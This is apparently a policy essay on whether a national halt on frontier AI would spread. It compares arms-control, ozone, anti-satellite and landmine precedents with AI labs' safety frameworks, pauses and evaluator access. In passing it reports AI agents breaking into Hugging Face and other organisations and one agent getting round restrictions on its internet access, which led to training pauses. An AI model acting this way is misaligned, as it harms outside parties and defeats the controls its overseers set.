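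These seven cases cannot show which method works better. All involve the same two superpowers, and some influenced others, as when the failure of the first moratorium shaped the 1963 talks. They are also famous, and people remember a gesture that led to a treaty better than one that a rival ignored. The same bias affects bargaining chips. The United States kept its multiple-warhead missiles out of the 1972 limits, the Soviet Union soon built its own, and few people list them as a successful chip. A fair count would include every programme that a government defended as a bargaining chip and then kept.

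Most of the first moves also required little sacrifice. Kennedy made his pledge after two years of heavy testing, Nixon gave up weapons his advisers thought the country could do without, and many of the weapons Bush withdrew had lost their purpose when the Soviet bloc collapsed. The Soviet government described Gorbachev's halt as a serious sacrifice, and it was the only one of the five moves that the other side refused to match. One case can't prove that large sacrifices fail, but there is no example among the five of a large sacrifice succeeding.

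In every case the country that moved first kept enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Its security did not depend on being ahead, so a rival's progress during a moratorium did limited harm. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the United States was months behind in preparing atmospheric tests, but its existing missiles and bombers still worked. By contrast, supporters of the AI race mainly want the United States to stay ahead, and a halted country's models become less useful as a rival's improve.

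An AI leader could therefore safely pause as the nuclear powers did only if it could rebuild its lead afterwards. In Gan's model, it could do so if it kept its researchers and data centres and the follower built nothing decisive during the pause. The decline of American missile defence after 1972 shows the risk of a long halt, since the United States kept its right to do research but lost interest in paying for it. A pause of a few months would be more like the test moratoriums, though it may use up most of the lead.

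When NATO decided in 1979 to deploy new intermediate-range missiles in Europe, it told Moscow what it wanted in return for deploying fewer. Reagan later offered to cancel the whole deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles. US chip export controls are the nearest AI equivalent of those NATO missiles, but they have come with no such offer.

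## Whether other countries follow an early mover

In the nuclear cases one superpower acted and the other responded. An American halt on AI would be aimed at more governments, and its supporters hope that they would copy it until continuing development looked unacceptable. Political scientists call this a norm cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) argues that a new norm passes through emergence, cascade and internalization, and that governments accept it for different reasons at each stage.

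During emergence, campaigners try to persuade governments that a familiar practice is wrong, often through an organisation such as the United Nations. Governments that agree at this stage do so mainly because of pressure at home. An American halt that Congress passed because voters feared superintelligence would be an example.

Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of the world's states have accepted it. Some of those states must also be critical, meaning that the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. In the case of landmines, France and Britain were critical because they produced mines, but a country that had never made or used them was not.

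After the tipping point, governments adopt the norm even if nobody at home is asking them to, because they want other states to regard them as respectable. Eventually officials comply out of habit and people stop arguing about it. Few governments today debate whether women should vote, for example.

Finnemore and Sikkink's theory of norms can become circular. According to reading notes on adambrown.info, their claim that slavery depended on a belief that it was appropriate has this problem. If the practice is the only evidence of the belief, the belief can't explain the practice. Similarly, several countries adopting a ban doesn't show that a norm spread among them, since each may have had its own reasons. A fair test therefore has to consider other possible causes.

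### The American ban on CFC sprays

People who want one country to halt AI development first often cite the effort to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were drifting up to the ozone layer and releasing chlorine. A single chlorine atom could destroy many ozone molecules.

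American companies and shoppers responded before the federal government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large consumer goods company, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that this threatened up to a quarter of the CFC business of DuPont, the world's largest producer. Oregon banned the sprays, and other states considered similar laws. The federal ban on CFCs in nonessential sprays, adopted in 1978 and fully in force by April 1979, mostly finished a change already under way. The ban was also cheap because manufacturers could use hydrocarbon gases, which cost less.

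The economists and management scholars Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter assessed the ban soon afterwards in Siebert's *Global Environmental Resources* (1982). They estimated that it had cut the American share of world CFC emissions from about half to roughly a fifth, though elsewhere in the paper they put the new share at a quarter. They warned that by acting alone the United States "may have seriously eroded its bargaining leverage".

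Before the ban, the United States was both the largest polluter and a victim of other countries' pollution, so other countries stood to gain from a deal that made it cut. Afterwards it was mainly a victim. It had already made its cheapest cuts and received few concessions for them. The remaining cuts, in refrigeration and foam, were far more expensive, so it might have to offer something else to get an agreement, such as trade concessions. Hoel's model of unilateral pollution cuts predicts this loss of bargaining power.

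Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter thought that a "demonstration effect" might make up for part of the lost leverage, and that the size of the American market still gave Washington influence. They did not conclude that the ban was a mistake, but they advised Washington to consider delaying any further cuts of its own until other countries agreed on the problem.

Interviews with European companies found some evidence of a demonstration effect. Most European spray manufacturers had prepared products with less CFC or none, even though many British managers thought the ozone theory was wrong. Europe had often adopted American rules before, and managers expected it to do so again. They could also analyse American sprays in their own laboratories, which saved them the research. But cheaper hydrocarbons and a planned European regulation also gave them reasons to switch, so the interviews can't show how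 much the American example added.

The example had much less influence in industries that lacked substitutes. Makers of refrigerators and foam were doing more research but had not changed their products. Makers of car air conditioners had done nothing, and one manager was puzzled to be asked for an interview.

Other countries followed the United States in restricting CFCs, but they gave up less than it had. West Germany's spray industry had agreed in 1977 to cut its use of CFCs by 30 per cent, and Sweden banned most CFC sprays. In 1980 the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, decided that its members should cut their use of CFCs in sprays to 30 per cent below 1976 levels by the end of 1981. It also froze its capacity to produce the gases, but its factories were running well below that capacity, so output could still grow.

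### The stalled talks

European producers gained market share from American ones despite the Community's measures. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that DuPont and other American manufacturers lost 20 per cent of the world market because of the US ban on CFC aerosols, while their European competitors kept selling CFCs for sprays. By the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam had more than offset the reduction from the ban.

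The United States also stopped leading. In 1980 its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed controls on other uses of CFCs, and producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist them. The Reagan administration took office the next year and had little interest in new regulation. New scientific reports estimated eventual ozone losses at 2 to 4 per cent, much lower than earlier estimates. DuPont ended its research on substitutes.

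International talks began under the United Nations Environment Programme in 1982. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries, known as the Toronto Group, proposed that all countries ban nonessential CFC sprays. The European Community proposed that all countries cap production capacity. Each side proposed a rule it had already adopted, so its own proposal would cost it almost nothing.

The deadlock supports the critics of moving first. The United States could no longer offer to ban its sprays in return for a European ban, because it had already banned them. Acting first also made the American rule look like a template for everyone else. In 2026, Chinese commentators similarly objected to an AI order partly defined by American companies.

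In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which required them to take "appropriate" measures without specifying any, but set up a process for adding binding limits later. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, argues that starting this way produced a stronger agreement, and sooner, than governments would have reached by waiting until they were ready to accept real cuts.

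### From deadlock to the Montreal Protocol

Two months after the convention, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica in early spring was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole". It alarmed the public, and American environmental groups called for immediate cuts.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every case they tested, and recommended capping production at its existing level. The company and the Alliance accepted international controls in September. DuPont's motives were partly commercial, as Maxwell and Briscoe show from interviews with its officials. The price of CFCs had hardly risen in real terms for more than a decade, while substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much. Only a few large companies could make the substitutes, but customers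 would not buy them while CFCs remained available, so a worldwide limit would create a market for them.

DuPont's change of position did not win over other governments. In his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, the former chief American negotiator Benedick (2005) recalled that the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union still opposed strong controls when formal negotiations opened in December. European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes. Company executives often sat on the European delegations, and the Americans once found an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer.

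The American government was also divided. Officials led by the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, tried to weaken the American proposal, and one White House staff member warned that it would "penalize our own industry". According to declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2024), President Reagan's economic advisers then estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would bring Americans benefits worth about 100 times the cost, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. A further 30 per cent cut also seemed worthwhile. Reagan sided with the negotiators in June 1987. In September governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their production of the main CFCs by about the end of the century.

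### Which explanation fits best

The example of the 1978 US ban on CFC sprays explains the European Community's modest cuts in sprays better than it explains the Montreal Protocol. European governments had seen the ban in effect for eight years and still opposed strong limits. American negotiators could point to it as proof that people would accept different sprays, but it did not show how to keep food cold without CFCs.

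New science better explains the timing of the Montreal Protocol. The discovery of the ozone hole renewed politicians' interest in the ozone layer, although scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, recalled that most scientists considered it an anomaly during the negotiations because it did not fit their models. About two weeks after the signing, an expedition announced strong evidence that chlorine was involved. In March 1988 a scientific panel confirmed that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Firm evidence explains the later tightening of the treaty, including a 1990 agreement to end production by 2000, better than it explains the original deal.

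DeSombre rejects the common assumption that governments could agree to limit CFCs because substitutes were ready. DuPont had stopped its research on substitutes around 1980 and restarted it only in 1986, when international limits seemed likely. The industry was still saying then that satisfactory alternatives would not arrive in the foreseeable future. Competitively priced substitutes for some uses appeared in 1988. DuPont knew of promising chemicals and thought it could develop them, which helps explain why it expected to gain from a limit, but it would not invest in them until a limit seemed likely.

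The threat of further American rules gave companies another reason to change sides. The State Department expected that without a treaty, the courts would force the EPA to require cuts at home. DuPont and its American competitors would then face strict rules while foreign companies did not, as had happened with sprays. DeSombre argues that they preferred uniform international rules to stricter domestic ones that seemed inevitable. This fits the idea that a national halt would make AI companies support a treaty. But DuPont had lived with the spray ban for years without asking for a treaty, and it changed its position when it expected new limits.

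An American threat to cut CFC production again could not by itself have put pressure on European companies, because they could have gained customers from the cut, as they had after 1978. They had more to fear from losing sales. Early in 1987 senators introduced bills that combined deep American cuts with restrictions on imports from countries that did not make similar ones. According to a footnote in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas 1992), Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told Congress that the bills helped his negotiations. The Montreal Protocol itself banned its members from buying CFCs from countries outside it.

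Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political pressure, science and profit were all necessary. One case can't prove that, but the dates show that the ban was not sufficient. Haas gives most weight to a network of scientists and officials who persuaded the United States and DuPont to act, which changed the situation that other governments and companies faced. In his account, American leadership mattered more through market power than through moral example.

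More than 100 countries ratified the Montreal Protocol within six years of the start of negotiations, and every country eventually did. The trade ban and a fund that paid poorer countries to replace CFCs gave governments material reasons to join, so the rapid spread isn't clear evidence of a norm cascade. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early in the talks that ozone was a "Rich man's problem", and rich countries set up the fund to answer that objection.

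### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

The anti-satellite pledge is closer to an AI halt, because it concerns a military technology and the United States moved first without a treaty. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile, scattering more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of this kind and invited other countries to make the same promise.

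In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea made the same pledge within months. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make it. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. By the end of 2023, 37 countries had made the pledge, including every member of the European Union.

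Only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites in missile tests, and by 2025 only the United States among them had pledged not to do so again. The countries that followed it had no such tests to give up. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the norm spread without the other critical states. Russia and China preferred their own draft treaty on weapons in space, and objected that the American proposal did not restrict developing or keeping the missiles. An American halt to AI development that left the best existing models in use would invite the same objection.

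The United States gave up little by pledging not to destroy satellites in missile tests. It last destroyed one with a missile in 2008, so it already knew it had the ability, and it depends on satellites more than any other country does. A rival could therefore learn almost nothing about American intentions from the pledge. Other countries can easily see whether anyone breaks it, because debris is visible from the ground, but they can't stop a president from abandoning it.

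No country carried out a destructive anti-satellite missile test in the three years after the United States pledged in 2022 not to conduct them. This is weak evidence that the pledge worked, because such tests were already rare. Eleven years passed between the American test of 2008 and India's in 2019, with no pledge in place.

### The landmine ban and the countries that left it

The United States took an early step against anti-personnel landmines in 1992, when Congress suspended exports of the mines for a year, and it later extended the suspension. Belgium passed a complete ban in 1995. The following year Canada invited governments to sign a treaty in Ottawa by the end of 1997, and 122 of them did. About 165 countries eventually joined.

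The United States helped start the norm against anti-personnel landmines when it stopped exporting them in 1992, but it did not join the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. It wanted an exception for mines in Korea, and the other governments refused. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out.

The political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that norms like this one can take off because great powers oppose them. Her examples are the landmine treaty and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China opposed both, and campaign groups and a few leading governments led the effort to bring other countries in. Governments that don't need a great power's agreement can write a stricter rule and finish it sooner.

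A treaty that some countries refuse to join can still achieve a lot if most of the harm comes from countries that accept it. Many members of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty destroyed their stockpiles of anti-personnel mines, the legal trade in these mines almost ended, and even the United States, which has not joined, largely stopped using them. But the treaty did not restrain Russia, another non-member, which has laid mines across Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in 2022.

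Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, and their governments said they might need the mines to defend themselves. Ukraine also moved to leave, although the treaty does not let a country at war complete its withdrawal until the war ends.

Five countries have left the Mine Ban Treaty. The great majority of members remain, but most of those have no hostile army on their border. The five that left had accepted the norm for years, and Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply. They left when they felt threatened by a neighbour that had never accepted it. A country that halted AI development while its rival continued would be in a similar position, and it might have less time to reverse its decision, because a country can buy mines faster than it can rebuild a lost lead in AI.

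### What is different about AI

More than a third of the world's states could come to support a halt on superintelligence with very little effect, because most of them, like most supporters of the anti-satellite pledge, would be giving up something they could not do anyway. By contrast, every country that cut its CFCs protected the ozone layer a little.

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan may also be critical because their companies make advanced chips or the equipment needed to produce them. If these governments refused to supply any country that was building superintelligence, they could put real pressure on a holdout, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban did. But they would have to apply the rule to American companies too, because if they supplied the United States and not China, Beijing would see the rule as the existing export controls under a new name.

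AI also offers a military advantage, which CFCs did not. A country that refused to give up CFCs gained cheaper refrigerators and some extra sales, but its rivals did not fear that it would dominate them.

The United States, the early mover on ozone, could also tolerate a long wait. The protocol came nine years after the American ban, and in the meantime the country lost part of a chemicals market. McGuire estimates that the American lead in AI is eight months. A scare like the ozone hole might persuade other governments sooner, but supporters of a halt can't count on one happening before the lead runs out.

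In the ozone case, DuPont accepted limits before it had a replacement in production, and the expectation of limits revived research into substitutes. An AI company might likewise support a treaty if it expected to sell profitable tools that complied with it, such as the controllable systems for medicine and engineering that Tegmark favours. Companies that were good at making such tools would gain from a ban on their competitors' more general models.

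A CFC substitute only had to do the same job without destroying ozone. The properties that made CFCs useful, such as being stable and not poisonous, were separate from the chlorine that did the damage, so chemists could look for a gas with those properties and no chlorine. Investors and armed forces want superintelligence for its ability to outperform people at almost everything, and that same ability makes it hard to control. Narrow tools might satisfy most customers, but a government that wants a decisive advantage over its rivals may find no substitute for superintelligence.

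## Whether AI companies have copied each other's safety commitments

No government has yet halted frontier AI development to see whether others would follow. But AI companies have been making public safety commitments since 2023, and some hoped their competitors would copy them. Their record is the closest thing to an observed case of one party in the AI race restraining itself first.

### How safety frameworks spread

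In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out what it would do as its models became more dangerous. The promises took an if-then form. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to add stricter protections against misuse and theft of the model. It grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels, describing the second and third in detail and leaving the higher ones largely undefined.

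The policy's original wording, as quoted by PC Gamer, also required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

Anthropic hoped its safety policy would start what it calls a race to the top, in which competitors would adopt similar policies and governments would later draw on them for laws. Two and a half years later, Anthropic (2026) concluded that this had largely worked, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy. Both call for stronger safeguards when models reach set thresholds of dangerous ability.

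Later that May, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. So the promise to stop had also spread, at least on paper. But the commitments were voluntary, each company set its own thresholds, and nobody could enforce them. Around the time of the Paris summit, Anthropic welcomed the companies' plans but argued that governments needed to enforce transparency about them.

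The Chinese company Zhipu signed in Seoul but missed the Paris deadline. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of safety commitments drawn up by China's government-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data, be more open about their work and support research on frontier risks. They did not name a level of danger at which they would stop. The similarity to Western promises shows that Chinese companies had taken up the subject, but they may have been following their own government's interest in AI safety more than any American example.

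Companies copied the format of a safety framework much more readily than its most demanding promise. A framework requires staff and testing, but a company can adopt one and keep training larger models. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, which included filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and found the cost reasonable. Some competitors have since added similar filters.

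### Exceptions for competitors, and the end of a promise to pause

The companies also wrote exceptions into their frameworks. In October 2024 Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Two months later OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to say so publicly if they used the exception.

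These clauses are a form of conditional restraint and share its main weakness, which is that the least careful developer can release all the others from their promises. Each company also decides whether a competitor's safeguards are good enough, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to decide that they are not.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic went further and removed its promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. But the policy states that this situation "has not yet arisen". One executive told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.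 McGuire and others make the same argument against an American halt.

Besides competition, Anthropic cited the difficulty of telling when a model had crossed a threshold. It had expected the thresholds to persuade other companies and governments that it was time to act together. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't easily show that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A government that stopped at a threshold could have the same difficulty convincing a rival that the danger was real.

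Anthropic also thought that some of the safeguards it would need at higher levels were more than any single company could provide. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states' top-priority hacking operations was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic wrote that the US government, meanwhile, had come to prioritise competitiveness over safety.

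The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". The policy adds commitments that apply when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are taking the same measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of such commitments. Anthropic thus moved from unilateral restraint with exceptions to conditional restraint.

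The reversal weakened the promises that remained. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI labs worthless. He asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. Anthropic had never had to prove that it would stop for long while its competitors carried on. When a company withdraws a promise before keeping it requires much sacrifice, its rivals learn little about what it would give up.

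In a report on 4 June 2026 about AI that builds its own successors, Anthropic called for a way for leading laboratories to slow or pause frontier training together. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes Anthropic's view that one laboratory pausing alone would accomplish much less. Anthropic wanted well-resourced laboratories in several countries to act under the same conditions, and some way to check that they had.

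The Fudan analysis found little response from the industry and doubted Anthropic's motives. The company had filed to go public three days before the call, and it released two new models five days after it. The analysis also criticized Anthropic for offering only a vague willingness to join a pause. The releases don't show that the offer was insincere, because Anthropic could keep releasing models and still pause if others did. But the offer was too vague for a competitor to accept.

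### Training pauses after accidents

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work without waiting for the other. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August Anthropic said that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

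OpenAI stopped again in September, halting a training run after an agent in it got round restrictions on its internet access. It said it would also pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop part of its work at short notice and survive, but they are weak evidence that restraint spreads. Each followed a failure in the company's own systems, and neither company promised to stay paused if the other did. OpenAI's accident may also have influenced Anthropic, since Amodei later wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Even then, Anthropic would have been responding to accidents rather than joining a competitor's pause.

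According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 15 September that the company had delayed a version of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, and implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. If companies can hold back a dangerous model on their own, they may see less need for a common limit. Konrad and Thum found a similar effect in their model of climate talks.

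### The promise to let evaluators in

The clearest case of one company matching another began on 12 September, when Amodei promised a team of outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic. He wanted the team to check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine models during and after training. He compared the arrangement to that of government supervisors who sometimes work inside the banks they regulate.

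Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he proposed no policy of his own. He later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

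In mid-October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

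Anthropic could not veto METR's findings, but it could require narrowly defined redactions, which METR could publicly dispute without revealing what they covered. Other evaluators had less freedom to publish; the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for instance, needed Anthropic's permission.

On 5 November, METR published its first assessment under the new arrangement, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions and which kinds of evidence are missing, but can't fully check the reasoning. Because Anthropic was still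 racing, it had a reason to hide the evidence that would have made its restraint easier to believe. The redactions may have been justified, since a safety report can also help competitors catch up.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

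Critics said that this fell short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything of substance. In the same report, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

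Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. He has also said that Anthropic's access falls short of the full promise, because both laboratories have intellectual property to protect. The table shows where the main promises stood in early December 2026.

| Promise | First made | Who made a similar one | What has happened since |
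|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Seoul signatories | Many companies have one, and some laws now require it |
| Stop if safeguards can't keep up | Anthropic, September 2023 | The Seoul signatories, with thresholds they set themselves | Anthropic dropped its version in February 2026 |
| Give outside evaluators employee-like access | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, the same day | Evaluators are at work in both, with narrower access at OpenAI |
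| Pause together | Anthropic proposed it in June 2026 | Altman agreed in September on pacing, not on a pause | Neither company has made a binding promise |

No Chinese developer is known to have matched the promise on evaluators or joined the call for a pause. The Fudan analysis is a Chinese response, but it came from a university.

### Why the companies copied what they did

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects through customers and the press, and thinks they are strongest when the company setting the example is in the lead. But he admits that a company that stays ahead also speeds up the whole field.

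He has an interest in his account being true, and Mowshowitz raises two doubts. Applicants may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about its importance. And a company that races to the frontier to set an example there also encourages others to race.

The first frameworks had other likely causes. METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting such policies to the industry in 2023, and the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have responded to the same pressures as Anthropic and might have produced something similar without its example, though that example probably influenced the timing and format. Since then, California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks. Anthropic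 says its policy helped inform these rules, which is plausible, but once a rule is in force, companies have to comply whatever other companies do.

Amodei's example better explains Altman's pledge, which came within a day of Amodei's and in almost the same terms. But the Hugging Face attack two months earlier had given OpenAI a strong reason to invite outsiders in. Altman wrote that pacing the frontier had been "a primary topic of discussions" at the company in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI was already worried, and Amodei's essay may have given it a specific promise to make.

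The companies signed the White House accord 17 days after the pledge, so the accord can't explain the pledge, though it may explain what OpenAI did afterwards. OpenAI presented its November programme as a way of meeting the accord, which calls for independent assessment but not for employee-like access. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge and took this as a sign of retreat. California sued OpenAI over loss of control of its models at about the time of the announcement. The suit may have added to the pressure on OpenAI, but it did not start the programme, because negotiations with evaluators had begun by October.

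The training pauses are the easiest to explain, because both companies paused after their own systems had attacked outsiders and neither needed a competitor's example to see that something had gone wrong. Public pressure was also highest after these accidents, so it is hard to tell whether the accidents themselves or the pressure led to the pauses. An accident at one company can persuade others that a danger is real, much as the ozone hole did, but these pauses were short and left most development running.

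### From companies to governments

American AI companies have more ways to influence one another than Washington and Beijing do. They recruit from the same pool of researchers, sell to many of the same customers and answer to the same courts. A researcher who turns down OpenAI for Anthropic can tell OpenAI why. Few researchers choose between Anthropic and DeepSeek, and Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese-controlled companies. Chinese leaders have other reasons to care about foreign opinion, but an American example would have little influence on them through the channels that Amodei describes.

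The companies also answer to governments. The federal government can call six rivals to the White House and ask each for the same promise, and a state can sue one that behaves recklessly. Neither has such power over China. If companies with all these links have copied mainly the less demanding promises, an American halt is unlikely to persuade China to join by example alone.

In other ways, companies have a harder time agreeing than governments do. Antitrust law may stop them from agreeing to slow down, so the lack of a joint pause is partly due to the law and doesn't show that competitors can never agree on one. Two governments can sign a treaty, pass laws that bind every developer in their territory and share the cost of monitoring. A national halt would also stop all of a country's companies at once, so none would fall behind the others.

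A government also has more to fear than lost sales if it falls behind. OpenAI could match Anthropic's offer on evaluators without losing its competitive position. The companies have not yet shown how a competitor responds when matching an offer would mean giving up its position, as China would have to do to match a halt.

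## Whether domestic AI oversight can show that a treaty could be verified

A rival that wanted to match a halt would still need to know that it could check the other side's compliance. Some supporters of national measures think a country can begin to show at home that such checks work, by registering large computing clusters, auditing training runs and placing inspectors in laboratories. It would then enter talks with methods tested in real data centres, staff trained to use them, and an agency that a treaty organisation could build on.

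Research gives some support to the idea that domestic AI oversight can show that a treaty could be verified. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that methods for checking a treaty could also serve domestic regulation. Many of the ideal technical tools don't exist yet, but they think physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for them. Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

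*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), by the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes how a treaty could rest on national law. Each country would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A joint secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. A country that already ran its half of the system could show the other side working equipment.

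### What inspectors would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, divides verification into four parts. If a treaty capped the size of training runs, inspectors would have to confirm that declared runs happened as reported, with the stated data, code and number of operations. They would also have to confirm claims about the finished model, such as its score on a test of dangerous knowledge, account for everything else that known data centres did, and look for undeclared data centres.

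| What a treaty would need checked | Domestic measure that would test it | What would remain untested |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs happened as reported | Audits that repeat part of a run and compare the results | Whether a government would help to falsify the records |
| Models have the properties claimed | Tests by a government institute | Whether developers would give foreigners the same access |
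| Known data centres did no other large runs | A register of clusters, with meters on their power use and network traffic | Whether the meters work when the state wants to fool them |
| Nobody has hidden data centres | Records of chip sales and protection for whistleblowers | Whether a government has hidden some of its own |

The third check is mostly accounting. Suppose a company says that half of a cluster's capacity went to a permitted training run last month and the other half to customers. If customer records show use of only a third of the cluster's capacity, inspectors would ask what the remaining sixth was used for. A regulator could practise this on any large cluster in its own territory.

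Baker and colleagues describe six ways to collect the evidence. Chips could log their own activity, or separate devices could read the traffic between chips or measure power use. The other three methods rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Governments could start using those three soon, but a small, loyal group might still keep a secret. A determined state could probably get round the technical methods until researchers improve them, so Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and teams that try to defeat the equipment, both of which domestic regulators could run.

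### What existed in 2026

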